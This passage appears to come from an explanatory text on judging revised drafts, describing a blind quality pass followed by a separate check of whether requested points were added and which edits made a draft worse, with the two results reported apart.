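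She needs a second pass after the blind scores are final. In this pass she should start from the request and check facts instead of quality, such as whether the answer mentions that the Moon's orbit is tilted. This check can also be blind, because a judge who receives the request and one draft at a time can do it for both drafts without knowing which came later. If both drafts contain the point, the request was unnecessary, and if neither does, the student ignored it.

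Other questions require the judge to see both drafts and know their order, such as whether the student dropped a correct sentence, changed a number nobody had questioned or removed a necessary "may". The X-ray readers who knew the order found far more of the changes that the panel considered important, and knowing the order may also help a judge find small edits. To limit the effect of expectations, the judge can quote each changed passage from both drafts and then say what the change did, with "made it worse" among the possible answers.

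The two passes should produce separate results. If a judge can adjust the quality score after confirming that the student followed the request, knowing that the answer is a revision can again influence that score. A report such as "6.4 before, 6.3 after, one of two requests met" shows the teacher that the revision complied in part and did not raise the quality.
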